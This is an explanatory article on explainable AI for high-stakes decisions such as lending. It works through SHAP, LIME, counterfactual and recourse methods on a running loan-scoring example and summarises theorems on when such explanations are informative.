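# Explainable AI in high-stakes decisions: seeing why a model gave an output and what change would alter it

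## What explanations are hoped to make possible

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to show people why an AI system gave a particular output. The usual example is a loan application that a lender refuses after a computer program assesses it. The applicant wants to know why the lender refused and what would have changed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives a two-sentence explanation that a lender could send to answer both questions: the loan was refused because the applicant's income was £30,000 a year, and an income of £45,000 would have been enough.

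Doctors, judges and engineers want to know why an AI system produced a diagnosis, a risk rating or a driverless car's swerve, and what change would alter that output. Researchers hope that good answers would let these professionals use AI systems that they currently cannot safely rely on or are not allowed to use.

### From a score to a refusal

A model is a calculation that turns facts about a case into an output. Each fact it uses, such as income or years in the current job, is called a feature. The calculation usually produces a number, called the score. The lender sets a threshold, the score at which the output changes from refusal to approval.

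Suppose the lender's model is a points scheme. Applicants get one point for every £1,000 of yearly income and one for every year in their present job, and they lose ten for each payment they missed in the last two years. They need 40 points to be accepted. Someone with £30,000, five years in the job and one missed payment scores 30 + 5 − 10 = 25, so the lender refuses. Nobody needs a special method to see why the applicant was refused or what would change the decision. The low income and the missed payment account for the refusal, and an income of £45,000 would bring the score to 40. Researchers call this an interpretable model, because a person can follow the whole calculation.

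Developers of large modern models give a training program many past cases with known results instead of writing down rules. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit those cases. Even a tiny model of this kind is hard to read. Wachter and colleagues built one that predicted law students' first-year grades from three features, and it had 941 weights. They wrote that the deep networks of 2017 had more than ten million.

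Such a model is commonly called a black box. The name is slightly misleading, because the lender can usually print out every weight but can't work out from them the reason for a decision. A lender can also keep a simple model secret, which leaves the applicant just as ignorant, but disclosing the model would fix that. The same model may also be clear to its developer but opaque to a scientist or a member of the public, as Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*.

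People can't read an explanation directly from a black box's calculation, so a separate method has to produce one after the model is built. This is called a post hoc explanation, and the method often works by feeding the model altered inputs and recording how the score changes. Some methods produce attributions, which assign each feature a share of the responsibility for the output. Others produce counterfactual explanations, such as the sentence about £45,000, by searching for a nearby input that would have produced a different output. In *Beware of “Explanations” of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026) find some irony in explaining one complicated algorithm by adding another. The points scheme's calculation is its own explanation, but a post hoc explanation can misdescribe what the model computed. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it describes the computation correctly.

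### Who hoped for what

The wish for AI systems that can explain their outputs is older than the term XAI. MYCIN, a medical AI system of the 1970s, had an explanation component. The term is generally traced to DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, which began a programme under that title in 2016.

DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), presents the problem as partly a result of AI's success. Early systems drew logical inferences from symbols that people could more or less read, so a trace of the steps could serve as an explanation. Those systems cost too much to build and broke down in messy real conditions. Machine learning worked better, but people could not read its internal workings. The programme's goal was that users should "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" the new systems. The word "appropriately" matters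 because an explanation that made people trust every output would defeat the purpose. In slides for the bidders' briefing, also titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2016) listed the questions a user would have. The first two are "Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?", and the rest concern when the system succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it and how to correct it.

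DARPA had two kinds of user in mind: an intelligence analyst who has to choose which of an algorithm's recommendations to pursue, and a test operator who has to choose which missions to use an autonomous vehicle for. By November 2017, eleven teams were developing explainable systems. In a programme update under the same title, Gunning (2017) saw the same need beyond the military, in medicine, finance, law, transportation and security.

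DARPA's programme assumed an inherent tension between accuracy and explainability, which others dispute. In its view, deep learning is the most accurate method and the least explainable, while simple decision trees are the reverse. Gunning's slides show this trade-off in a chart, but the explainability axis is labelled "notional", so the chart is an illustration rather than a measurement. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) acknowledges the hope that explanations would ease the problems black boxes cause in healthcare and criminal justice. She expects them to perpetuate bad practice instead, and wants designers to build interpretable models from the start. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes the proposal as a rule that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives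 without proving that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. If an interpretable model is nearly always similarly accurate, most lenders and courts do not need post hoc explanations, and the hope for them applies only to tasks where interpretable models do clearly worse.

Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help people understand a decision about them, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change to get a better result next time. They argued that none of these aims requires people to understand the inside of the model, which would be difficult because human working memory holds about seven items. They proposed that organisations should give counterfactual explanations on request for any automated decision, favourable or not. They acknowledged that a handful of counterfactuals cannot supply the statistics needed to judge whether a lender treats groups of people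 fairly, and that counterfactuals may not be enough when someone has to understand how the whole system works.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, expresses a larger hope, that better interpretability would let developers set bounds on the range of a model's possible errors. Amodei writes that developers grow generative AI systems more than they build them, and that the resulting models perform important tasks using billions of numbers in ways nobody can yet trace. According to Amodei, this opacity keeps AI out of high-stakes financial and safety-critical settings, because developers cannot fully limit a model's behaviour and a few mistakes could do great harm. Amodei adds that opacity is also a legal obstacle in some uses, such as mortgage assessment, where the law requires explainable decisions (how far the law really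 shuts out opaque models is a separate matter).

The loan applicant wants an account of one output, while Amodei wants something like a brain scan of the whole model, good enough to reveal a wide range of faults before anyone relies on the model. The essay uses "features" to mean concepts that researchers find inside a model, not input facts such as income. Amodei would bet on a reliable scan within five to ten years. He also discloses that Anthropic had a commercial interest in interpretability and meant to apply it in industries that especially value explained decisions.

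### What a good answer would permit

In medicine, a good explanation would let a doctor reject an output that rests on the wrong evidence, without knowing anything about the model's weights. Suppose a model reads a chest X-ray and reports a collapsed lung. If the explanation points to the dark rim where air has pushed the lung from the chest wall, the radiologist has reason to take the report seriously. If it points to the letters a technician placed in the corner of the film, the model has probably learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no valid bearing on it. Perhaps one hospital put those letters on the films of its sickest patients.

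A good explanation gives the borrower a reason for the decision and a way to qualify. Someone who learns that they needed another £15,000 of income knows that a rise of £2,000 is too small to justify reapplying.

Lawyers and judges would use the same information to review a decision. Wachter and colleagues note that an organisation may hold tens of thousands of items of data on a person. Someone who suspects an error but does not know which items affected the decision has to check them all. In the points scheme, an applicant who learns that a missed payment took ten points off their score can look for the bank statement that proves the payment arrived. The correction raises the score to 35, so this applicant still needs another £5,000 of income. An explanation can also reveal a ground for complaint that the person never suspected. When Wachter and colleagues used their law-school model to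 find what would bring two Black students up to an average predicted grade, each answer included a change of race.

Engineers of safety-critical systems, by contrast, need to know about outputs the system has not yet given. DARPA's test operator has to judge how an autonomous vehicle will behave on missions its designers did not foresee, and Amodei wants bounds on what a model can get wrong. Explanations of individual braking decisions, however many, do not provide this knowledge unless they reveal something general about how the model works, which makes engineering the hardest of the four fields for post hoc explanation to serve.

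### Four claims inside the hope

These hopes all depend on four claims: the explanation is true of the model, making the change it names has the predicted effect, people make better decisions with it, and institutions accept it. Any one of these claims can be false even if the others are true.

An explanation of the model is easy to mistake for an explanation of the world. Martens and colleagues separate the question "why did the system deny me credit" from the question "why am I not credit-worthy". Only the first is about the model, which may predict well from features that do not cause the outcome. An explanation can answer even the first question wrongly. In one of their illustrations, a lender's explanation cites stable employment although the model does not use it. Afroogh and colleagues argue that post hoc explanation is close to self-defeating. If a second, readable model matched the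 black box completely, people could read that model instead, and there would be no black box left to explain. Any post hoc explanation of a real black box must therefore be unfaithful, or at best of unknown faithfulness. This argument is strong against a simple model that stands in for the whole of a complicated one, but weaker against a statement about one applicant. "At £45,000 the score would have reached the threshold" can be exactly true of a model with ten million weights, and anyone with access to the model can check it by running the altered application.

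Such a check shows what the model does with an altered form, but it is less certain what will happen to a person who actually makes the change. Suppose the applicant reaches £45,000 by taking a new job. The applicant loses the five points for years of service, the score comes to 45 + 0 − 10 = 35, and the lender refuses again. Wachter and colleagues foresaw this problem with linked features. They also recognised that the advice holds only while the lender keeps the same model, and suggested that a lender could promise by contract to honour it for a fixed period. Researchers use the word recourse for a change that the affected person can make and that does reverse the decision. The gap between changing a score and helping the person is wider in medicine. Wachter and colleagues also used a model that scored women's risk of diabetes, and for one woman the counterfactual was an insulin level of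 154.3. Reaching that level would change her score but might not make her healthier, and they accept that doctors choosing a treatment may need a model of causes.

To test whether explanations help people decide better, DARPA planned from the outset to measure users' satisfaction separately from their understanding of the system and their performance on the task. In *Explainable AI (XAI)* (July 2021), DARPA's Matt Turek summed up user studies with about 12,700 participants. People preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. In one study, radiologists saw example X-rays chosen to show how a model diagnosed collapsed lungs, and they predicted the model's answer better than they predicted the condition itself. They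 had learned something about the model, but this doesn't show that they diagnosed better. Results were more encouraging for one of the eleven teams, which paired people with AI helpers in a version of the strategy game StarCraft II. The team's paper, *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), reports that explanations improved both the players' understanding of the AI and the joint performance. Explanations can also lead to over-reliance, which means accepting an output when it is wrong. Martens and colleagues describe a doctor who follows flawed treatment advice because the explanation agrees with what the doctor already believed.

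Institutions also want explanations for their own purposes. In Turek's slides, regulators want defensible patterns of decisions and compliance with policy, while users want help with the decision in front of them. An explanation can satisfy a regulator without helping an applicant or being candid. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank whose model illegally uses gender. Several counterfactual explanations are true for each refused applicant, and the bank automatically discards those that mention gender and sends out the rest. Every letter is accurate, and a regulator who read only the letters would find nothing to object to.

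## How a model's reasons and the change that would flip its output are computed

In the points scheme described earlier, a missed payment always subtracts ten points, so anyone can read a feature's contribution directly from the rules. This no longer works when one feature's effect depends on another's value. Large models contain many such interactions, but a model with only one is enough to show how explanation methods handle them.

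Suppose a lender scores applicants by adding 5 × income to 10 × savings, both in thousands of pounds, and subtracting a penalty for a late payment. The penalty is 120 if savings are below 5 and 40 otherwise, perhaps because people with low savings who missed a payment often went on to default in the lender's past cases. The lender approves scores of 150 or more. An applicant with an income of 30, savings of 2 and a late payment scores 150 + 20 − 120 = 50, so the lender refuses.

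### Dividing the shortfall among the features

An attribution compares the applicant with a reference applicant. In this example, the reference applicant has an income of 50, savings of 10 and no late payment, which gives a score of 250 + 100 = 350. The real applicant scores 300 points lower, and the attribution divides this difference among the three features.

One way is to start from the reference applicant and put in the real applicant's values one at a time. Putting in the income lowers the score from 350 to 250, the savings lower it to 170, and the late payment lowers it to 50, so the late payment seems to lower the score by 120 points. But if the late payment goes in first, the savings are still 10, so the smaller penalty applies and the late payment lowers the score by only 40. The other 80 points come from having low savings and a late payment together, and this method attributes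 all of them to whichever of the two goes in second.

SHAP deals with this by averaging over every possible order. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based it on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Three features can go in in six orders:

| Order | Income | Savings | Late payment |
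|---|---|---|---|
| Income, savings, late payment | −100 | −80 | −120 |
| Income, late payment, savings | −100 | −160 | −40 |
| Savings, income, late payment | −100 | −80 | −120 |
| Savings, late payment, income | −100 | −80 | −120 |
| Late payment, income, savings | −100 | −160 | −40 |
| Late payment, savings, income | −100 | −160 | −40 |
| **Average (SHAP value)** | **−100** | **−120** | **−80** |

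The averages add up to −300, as they should. Income subtracts 100 points in every order because it doesn't interact with the other features. Savings alone subtract 80 points and the late payment alone subtracts 40. Together they subtract a further 80, which the averaging splits equally between them.

For any number of features M, the SHAP value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

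Here S is a set of features that leaves out i, |S| is the number of features in it, and the sum runs over every such set. v(S) is the score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values, so the second bracket is the change in score when feature i joins the set. The exclamation mark means a factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1). The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For savings, the four sets are the empty set, income alone, the late payment alone, and both. Their fractions are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, and the changes in score are −80, −80, −160 and −160, so the weighted sum is again −120.

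Lundberg and Lee chose this average because they proved that, among explanations that give each feature one number and add the numbers up, only the Shapley value has three properties. The numbers must add up to the model's actual output, an absent feature must get zero, and a feature's number must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. The proof assumes that an explanation should be a sum with one number per feature. Such a sum has to divide the effect of an interaction between two features, and splitting it equally is a convention.

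Exact calculation soon becomes too slow because each extra feature doubles the number of combinations. Three features have eight combinations, and twenty have more than a million. Software therefore usually estimates the values from a sample of combinations.

The result also depends on the reference applicant. Suppose the reference has savings of 4 instead of 10, which gives a score of 290. Savings are now below 5 throughout, so the late payment lowers the score by the full 120 points in every order. The SHAP values become −120 for the late payment, −100 for income and −20 for savings, which reverses the ranking. Both sets of values are correct, because each explains the gap between the applicant and a different reference. Software often averages over many reference applicants from the lender's records. Averaging over just these two would give −100 for income, −70 for savings and −100 for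 the late payment.

*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) used records from Lending Club, a US peer-to-peer lender, to simulate a system that refuses anyone with a predicted chance of default above 23%. One refused applicant had asked for $16,122 more than the average borrower and had an income $9,065 lower. Against a reference estimated from the rest of the application, the request was only $123 too high, but the income was $32,568 too low. The size of the loan was enough to explain the refusal under the average reference, whereas low income was the only explanation under the tailored one. A lender who is free to choose the reference therefore has some freedom to choose the reason it gives.

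### A straight line near the applicant

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) produces attributions by making many altered copies of the input, running them through the model, and fitting a simple formula to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few features. Copies close to the original count for more, so the formula describes the model's behaviour only for similar inputs. LIME alters text by deleting words, and photographs by replacing patches with the average of the surrounding ones. Researchers often show attributions for images as heat maps.

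Near the refused applicant, everyone with a late payment has savings below 5 and gets the large penalty. If the program alters only income and savings, and only slightly, the fitted line is 5 × income + 10 × savings − 120, which matches the model exactly in that range. At savings of 5, the line gives a score of 80, but the model gives 160 because the penalty is smaller there. Fitting the line over a wider neighbourhood would include this drop in the penalty but spread it over the whole range of savings, making the line slightly wrong nearly everywhere. Wachter and colleagues describe a trade-off between how well the simple formula fits, how easy it is to understand, and how large a region it covers. They doubted that anyone knew how to explain those limits to a lay audience.

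Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's fitting procedure yields Shapley values, which SHAP reports, if the copies mix the applicant's values with reference values and are weighted in one particular way. In the loan example, with the original reference, the fitted sum matches the model exactly for the reference applicant (350) and the real one (50). For four of the six mixed profiles, including the applicant without the late payment, the sum is 40 points too low. Anyone who reads the SHAP value of −80 as "remove the late payment and gain 80 points" would expect a score of 130 and another refusal, but the model gives 150 + 20 = 170, which is an approval.

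### Searching for a change that flips the decision

To find what would have changed the decision, a program can search for it directly. Wachter and colleagues turn the training procedure round: they hold the weights fixed and adjust the applicant. Their program looks for the altered applicant x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the real applicant, f(x′) is the score of the altered one and y′ is the score wanted, here 150. The first term is large when the score misses the target, and the second, d, is the distance between the two applicants. The number λ sets the balance between the terms. The program raises λ step by step until the score comes close enough to the target. Because such a search can get stuck, it also starts from several random points and keeps the best answer, and the other answers can serve as alternative explanations.

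The proposed changes depend largely on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues first summed squared differences in their model of law students' grades. Because grade averages span only a few points and entrance-test scores span dozens, changing a grade average added little to the distance. With race restricted to its two recorded values, the search proposed a grade average of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another. The researchers settled on summing absolute differences, each divided by the feature's typical spread in the data (its median absolute deviation). This puts features on a common scale and tends to leave most of them unchanged. The new proposals kept every student's grade average and changed the test score instead.

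Say the typical spread is 10 for income and 4 for savings, and count any change to a yes-or-no feature as a distance of 1. Raising savings from 2 to 5 is then a distance of 3/4 = 0.75, and it gives a score of 150 + 50 − 40 = 160. Raising income from 30 to 50 is a distance of 2 and gives exactly 150. Having no late payment is a distance of 1 and gives 170. All three work alone, and the savings change is the nearest. (A search that follows the slope of the score could miss it, because at savings of 2 nothing in the slope gives away the jump at 5. With three features a program can simply try the combinations.)

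The squared term in Wachter and colleagues' formula penalises a score for being too high as well as too low. If λ is very large, the best answer is savings of 5 and an income of 28, which scores exactly 150, so the applicant would have to take a pay cut to remove ten surplus points. Stopping when the score is close enough reduces the problem. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, removed it by using a penalty that falls to zero once the score is safely past the threshold. They also worried that pulling a model's output probability all the way to 1, when anything above 0.5 would do, produces needlessly drastic advice.

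### The top-ranked feature need not be the one to change

With the original reference applicant, the two kinds of explanation look like this side by side:

| Feature | SHAP value | Change that flips the decision alone | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | −120 | from 2 to 5 | 160 |
| Income | −100 | from 30 to 50 | 150 |
| Late payment | −80 | no late payment | 170 |

The late payment ranks last, yet removing it would reverse the refusal and leave the applicant with the most points to spare. The ranking describes how the applicant fell 300 points below the reference. The applicant needs to regain only 100 of those points, and an average over orders does not show which changes would do that.

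SHAP can explain the decision instead of the score if approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, but the attributions don't show how many features the applicant would have to match to be approved. SHAP again starts from the reference applicant and puts in the real values one by one. The decision changes to refusal only when the third value goes in, whichever feature that is, so each feature gets −1/3. Under this rule, the applicant could match the reference on any one feature and be approved. If the lender were much stricter and required 320 points, the first value to go in would cause a refusal, whichever it was. Each feature would again get −1/3, but the applicant would have to match the reference on all three to be approved.

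Fernández-Loría and colleagues first made this argument with small artificial models, then found the same pattern in the Lending Club data. For one refused loan, either a smaller loan or a higher income would have been enough for approval. When they made the lender stricter by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant needed both. SHAP, restricted to those two features, gave each a weight of 0.5 in both cases. They also compared two refused loans with the same leading features in their SHAP explanations. One had six counterfactual explanations and the other had fifteen, but they shared only one, that the loan was too large. In one of the artificial models, the feature with the largest weight had no effect on the decision because the score was far above the threshold with or without it.

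SHAP values may still be useful to someone who wants to know which features generally push a model's scores up or down, and none of this makes them false. Fernández-Loría and colleagues note that the developers of such methods did not design them to explain decisions. But a refused applicant who receives a list of the top three factors will probably read it as a list of things to fix, which SHAP values cannot justify.

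### From any change to one the person can make

A change that flips the model's output may still be useless as advice. Researchers have gradually added conditions to the search, mostly because it had suggested absurd changes.

The simplest requirement is that a counterfactual change few features. Suppose a search suggests changing savings to 5 and income from 30 to 33, which scores 175. Mothilal and colleagues reset small numerical changes to their original values as long as the decision stays favourable. Resetting income to 30 lowers the score to 160, which is still favourable, so the applicant only has to change savings.

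The altered applicant should also be someone who could exist. Wachter and colleagues note that in image recognition, searching for the smallest change often produces an alteration that people can barely see and that doesn't correspond to any real photograph. They consider it at least as important for the answer to come from a possible world as for it to be close to the original. Later methods often require the altered applicant to resemble people in the data.

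An applicant who can't save may be able to earn more, so several different options are better than one. DiCE, a method by Mothilal and colleagues, searches for a set of options at once. It penalises options that fail to flip the decision or lie far from the applicant, and it adds a bonus for variety. The bonus is the determinant of a table whose entry for each pair of options is 1/(1 + the distance between them). For two options, the bonus is 1 − k², where k is the entry for the pair. Two identical options have k = 1 and get no bonus. The savings change and the late-payment change are 1.75 apart on the scale used above, so k is about 0.36 and the bonus is about 0.87.

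In tests on four datasets, nearly all of DiCE's options were distinct and flipped the decision, even when the researchers asked for ten. Searches without the bonus for variety returned more duplicates and failures as the number rose. The more varied options were farther from the applicant, since options that differ from one another can't all be close to the same person. Some were also absurd, such as telling an unmarried 22-year-old woman, whom a model predicted to earn less than $50,000 a year, to be a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree. Mothilal and colleagues let users limit each feature's range or prevent it from changing, and they expect a person to filter out some of the unrealistic options.

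*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) made such limits part of the definition of recourse. Its program looks for the easiest action that flips the decision, choosing only from a list of actions open to that person. The list excludes changes to age, and it allows a person to gain a doctorate but not to lose one. In the loan example, it would also exclude removing the late payment, unless the record is mistaken, because nobody can undo a missed payment.

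Ustun and colleagues' program can also prove that no change the applicant could make would get them approved. Suppose the applicant could raise their income to 35 at most and their savings to 4. Their best possible score is 175 + 40 − 120 = 95, so this lender's model offers them no recourse. A search like Wachter and colleagues' would fail here, but its failure wouldn't prove that recourse was impossible. The program covers only linear models (those that add up weighted features, as the points scheme does) and rule-based models that can be rewritten in that form. For other models, Ustun and colleagues suggest fitting a linear model around the applicant's case, which may find good advice but can't prove that there is none.

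The researchers used the method to audit models before anyone relies on them. On records of 30,000 credit-card holders, they trained nine versions of a model that differed in how strongly training discouraged the use of many features. The versions were about equally accurate, but in the strictest ones some people had no recourse, and the rest needed a median shift of 39 percentiles in some feature, up from 20. They traced the loss of recourse to a feature recording whether a person had ever defaulted, and suggested replacing it with one recording whether the person had defaulted recently. An attribution for one refused applicant would be unlikely to reveal this problem. The audit depends on the researchers' assumptions about what people can change. They assumed people could change their spending, payments and education, but someone working three jobs might say they can't change any of these.

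To address that problem, Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, propose asking people beforehand which features they can't change and how hard they would find it to change the others. In their experiments, excluding the features people said they couldn't change made the recommendations substantially less likely to flip the decision and less realistic, because fewer possible changes remained. Accounting for difficulty worsened the recommendations less, but the method still sometimes recommended changing the feature a person least wanted to change. The individual limits also revealed differences between social groups that a single list of possible actions had hidden. A lender can therefore report that everyone has recourse partly because it hasn't asked people what they can't change.

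A distance measure also leaves out how long a change takes. An applicant saving £250 a month needs a year to raise their savings from £2,000 to £5,000, while someone with a car to sell may need a week. In *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, Beretta (2026) argues that effort is subjective and that recommendations should account for how long an action takes to work. Beretta warns that advice that ignores time may widen existing inequalities.

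### When one change brings about another

All the searches so far change one feature and hold the rest fixed, but in people's lives a change in one feature often changes others. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) shows how ignoring this leads to bad advice. In its example, a person earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, and a lender approves if salary plus five times the balance reaches $225,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But suppose people save 30% of their salary. A rise to $85,000 then also adds $3,000 to the balance, and 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000. The person therefore needs a rise of only $10,000, not the $25,000 given by the counterfactual explanation.

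Acting on a counterfactual can also fail to change the prediction. Suppose a farming team learns that its rice would do better at a higher altitude and moves the paddy uphill. Higher ground is colder, so the predicted yield may not improve. Karimi and colleagues prove that acting on a counterfactual is in general guaranteed to work only if the features a person changes have no effect on any other feature in the model.

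Their remedy is to search over actions instead of altered applicants. The calculation uses a causal model, a set of equations that describe how each feature depends on the others. It first uses the person's current data to work out the background circumstances that the equations leave open. It then changes the feature the person acts on, recalculates the features that depend on it, and runs the result through the lender's model. In the running example, suppose again that savings equal 0.3 × income plus a personal amount. The applicant has savings of 2 and an income of 30, so the personal amount is 2 − 9 = −7. At an income of 40, their savings become 12 − 7 = 5, the penalty drops, and the score is 200 + 50 − 40 = 210, so the advice changes from "earn 50" to "earn 40".

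Karimi and colleagues assume that someone knows the full set of causal equations and that there are no hidden common causes, but a lender will rarely have such a complete model. Wachter and colleagues deliberately left causes out, partly because building an accurate causal model and explaining it to the public would be extremely hard. They add that treating features as separate makes sense when people use a counterfactual to check their records for mistakes, since a mistyped income does not alter anyone's savings. Budde and colleagues similarly see counterfactuals without causes as useful mainly for auditing a model. That distinction seems fair. For advice, even a rough idea of which features affect which others is probably safer than assuming that none do.

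### How easily the advice breaks

The nearest change, savings of 5, gives a score of 160, ten points above the threshold. But if the applicant saves the money by moving to a cheaper town, where the same work pays 27 instead of 30, the score is 135 + 50 − 40 = 145, and the lender refuses again. As with the new job in the points scheme, the explanation was true only if everything else stayed constant, which it seldom does over the months it takes to save £3,000. Searching for the smallest change makes this worse, because it looks for a point just past the threshold.

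Ustun and colleagues suggest adding a buffer to the advice, so that the applicant would still be approved after some other changes. With savings of 6, the applicant's income could fall to 26 and they would still score 150. The applicant has to save another £1,000 for this buffer, and may turn out not to have needed it.

Another approach is to tell the applicant how far the advice holds. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, observe that a person told to raise a bank balance by $10,000 will naturally assume that $12,000 would also work, and that being two years older by then won't matter. With a complicated model, both assumptions can be wrong, and the applicant has no way to tell. Günther and colleagues want the lender to check such assumptions and state the results on a card. Their sample card, for a model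 trained on German credit records, advises an applicant to open a savings account and build it up to 100 Deutschmarks. It adds that any larger sum will also work as long as the applicant does not open a checking account, and that a new job or more dependants could change the decision.

Their sample model was a decision tree, whose limits are easy to work out. Finding those limits for a large model may be much harder, and sometimes there may be almost no region where the advice is stable. The companion paper, *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026), proves that if nothing limits a model's complexity, neither SHAP values nor counterfactuals support firm conclusions about its other predictions. For the lender in the example, the card would be short: "Savings of 5 or more are enough as long as your income stays at 28 or above."

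## What mathematical proofs show about explanations

An applicant who gets an explanation without such a card has to guess how far it holds. Mathematicians have studied when there is any basis for such a guess, and have found that for complicated models the explanation alone often provides none.

### What an explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues start from what the applicant already knows about the kind of model the lender uses. Perhaps it is a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions that ends in a score, with at most three questions in a row. Call this family of models F. Some models in F would give the applicant the score they actually received, and F_predict is the set of those models. F_explain is the smaller set that also fits the explanation. Now draw some other applicants at random and list every combination of outputs that the models in F_predict could give them, then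 do the same for F_explain. The explanation is informative if there is some chance, however small, that the list for F_explain is shorter. In symbols, with S for the sample and F|S for the combinations of outputs that models in F can produce on it:

Pr( F_explain|S ⊊ F_predict|S ) > 0

This standard is easy to meet. A tree that asks three questions in a row sorts people into at most eight groups and gives each group one score. It could refuse the applicant and seven others with eight different scores. Once the lender reveals an altered application that the model would approve, at least one group must have an approving score, which leaves at most seven different scores for the eight refusals. The counterfactual therefore counts as informative because it rules out eight different refusal scores, though few applicants would care about that.

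Many explanations fail even this test when the model could be complicated. Suppose the model could be any continuous function, meaning its score never jumps. For any thousand other applicants and any combination of decisions about them, some continuous function makes exactly those decisions, refuses this applicant, and approves the same applicant with savings of 5. The applicant can't rule out another refusal with savings of 5 and a penny. Günther and colleagues proved that collecting any finite number of explanations doesn't help.

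Their main results are these:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model may be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (the slope of the score at the applicant) | any differentiable function, even with a cap on its steepness | steepness has a cap and the slope can't change too fast |
| SHAP | any decision tree | the tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchor (a rule such as "late payment and savings below 5: refused in 95% of cases") | any decision tree, if the rule has exceptions | the tree's depth has a known limit, or the rule has no exceptions |
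| Counterfactual from an ordinary search | any differentiable function or decision tree | the tree's depth has a known limit |
| Counterfactual guaranteed to be the nearest | (no such case among these families) | the model is any differentiable function or decision tree |

The negative proofs change the model in a tiny region so that it matches the explanation, without changing its output for any sampled applicant. For a gradient, the region is a small ball around the applicant. Even a nearly straight-line model can have ripples that are too small to matter but make its slope at any one point meaningless. SHAP is vulnerable too, although it draws on the model's behaviour far from the applicant. It depends only on the average score and on profiles that share at least one exact value with the applicant, such as an income of £30,127, and a deep enough tree can treat those profiles differently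 from everyone else.

A counterfactual proven to be the nearest does better, because every closer profile must get the same decision as the applicant. On the scale used earlier, savings of 5 lies at a distance of 0.75, and no closer change works. The applicant can therefore rule out every smaller change, including a rise in income to 37. The guarantee covers only changes that fail, so it doesn't establish what happens when savings exceed 5. Ordinary search software can't give even this guarantee, because it stops at a good answer without proving that it is the best.

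The theorems apply to tables of data, not to photographs or text. They also assume that features vary continuously, which a yes-or-no entry for late payments does not, and they cover only conclusions that are certain. An applicant who thinks lenders probably use well-behaved models can reasonably guess that savings of 6 will be enough, but that confidence has to come from knowing something about the model, not from the explanation. Günther and colleagues leave this kind of probabilistic reasoning to future work. They also accept that uninformative explanations can give useful hints to someone debugging a model.

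### Attributions and the effect of a change

An informative explanation may still not answer the question a person has. Whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower their score matters to most applicants, and *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies that question.

Their main theorem covers attributions that are both complete and linear. An attribution is complete if its values add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score. It is linear if it treats each feature separately whenever the model adds up separate effects. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the slope of the score along a straight path from the reference to the applicant.

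Suppose a lender scores applicants on income alone, and an applicant earning £30,000 is compared with a reference income of £50,000. Model A gives 5 points per £1,000, so the applicant scores 150 and the reference scores 250. Model B gives the same two scores, but its score falls by 5 points per £1,000 between £25,000 and £35,000, then climbs to 250 at £50,000. Under completeness, the attribution for income is −100 in both models. Yet a pay rise to £33,000 would raise the applicant's score to 165 under model A and lower it to 135 under model B.

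Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such pairs exist for any two local behaviours a person might want to tell apart. They treat the person as running a test between two hypotheses, say "more income raises the score" and "more income lowers it". The test's specificity is how often it is sure to keep the first hypothesis when that is true, and its sensitivity is how often it is sure to reject it when the alternative is true. For any way of reading a complete and linear attribution,

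specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

The theorem requires a family of models that can bend as model B does, such as ordinary neural networks, and a reference at least partly outside the neighbourhood in question. It doesn't apply to linear models or to purely local methods, and for a small enough change the plain gradient gives the correct answer. It is a worst-case result over the whole family, so the methods it covers might work better on the models people actually train.

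Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets (five tables and three image collections). They compared the attributions with how the networks' outputs changed when one feature moved by up to a tenth of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did so on images.

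Part of this result comes from how Bilodeau and colleagues read the attributions. In the test about raising or lowering a feature, they took a larger attribution as a sign that raising the feature raises the score. In the running example, income has a SHAP value of −100 because the applicant earns less than the reference, yet more income would raise the score. A careful reader would allow for this, though the theorem applies to careful readers too. Bilodeau and colleagues point to published work that reads attributions in much the same way, so the experiment is a fair test of a common habit.

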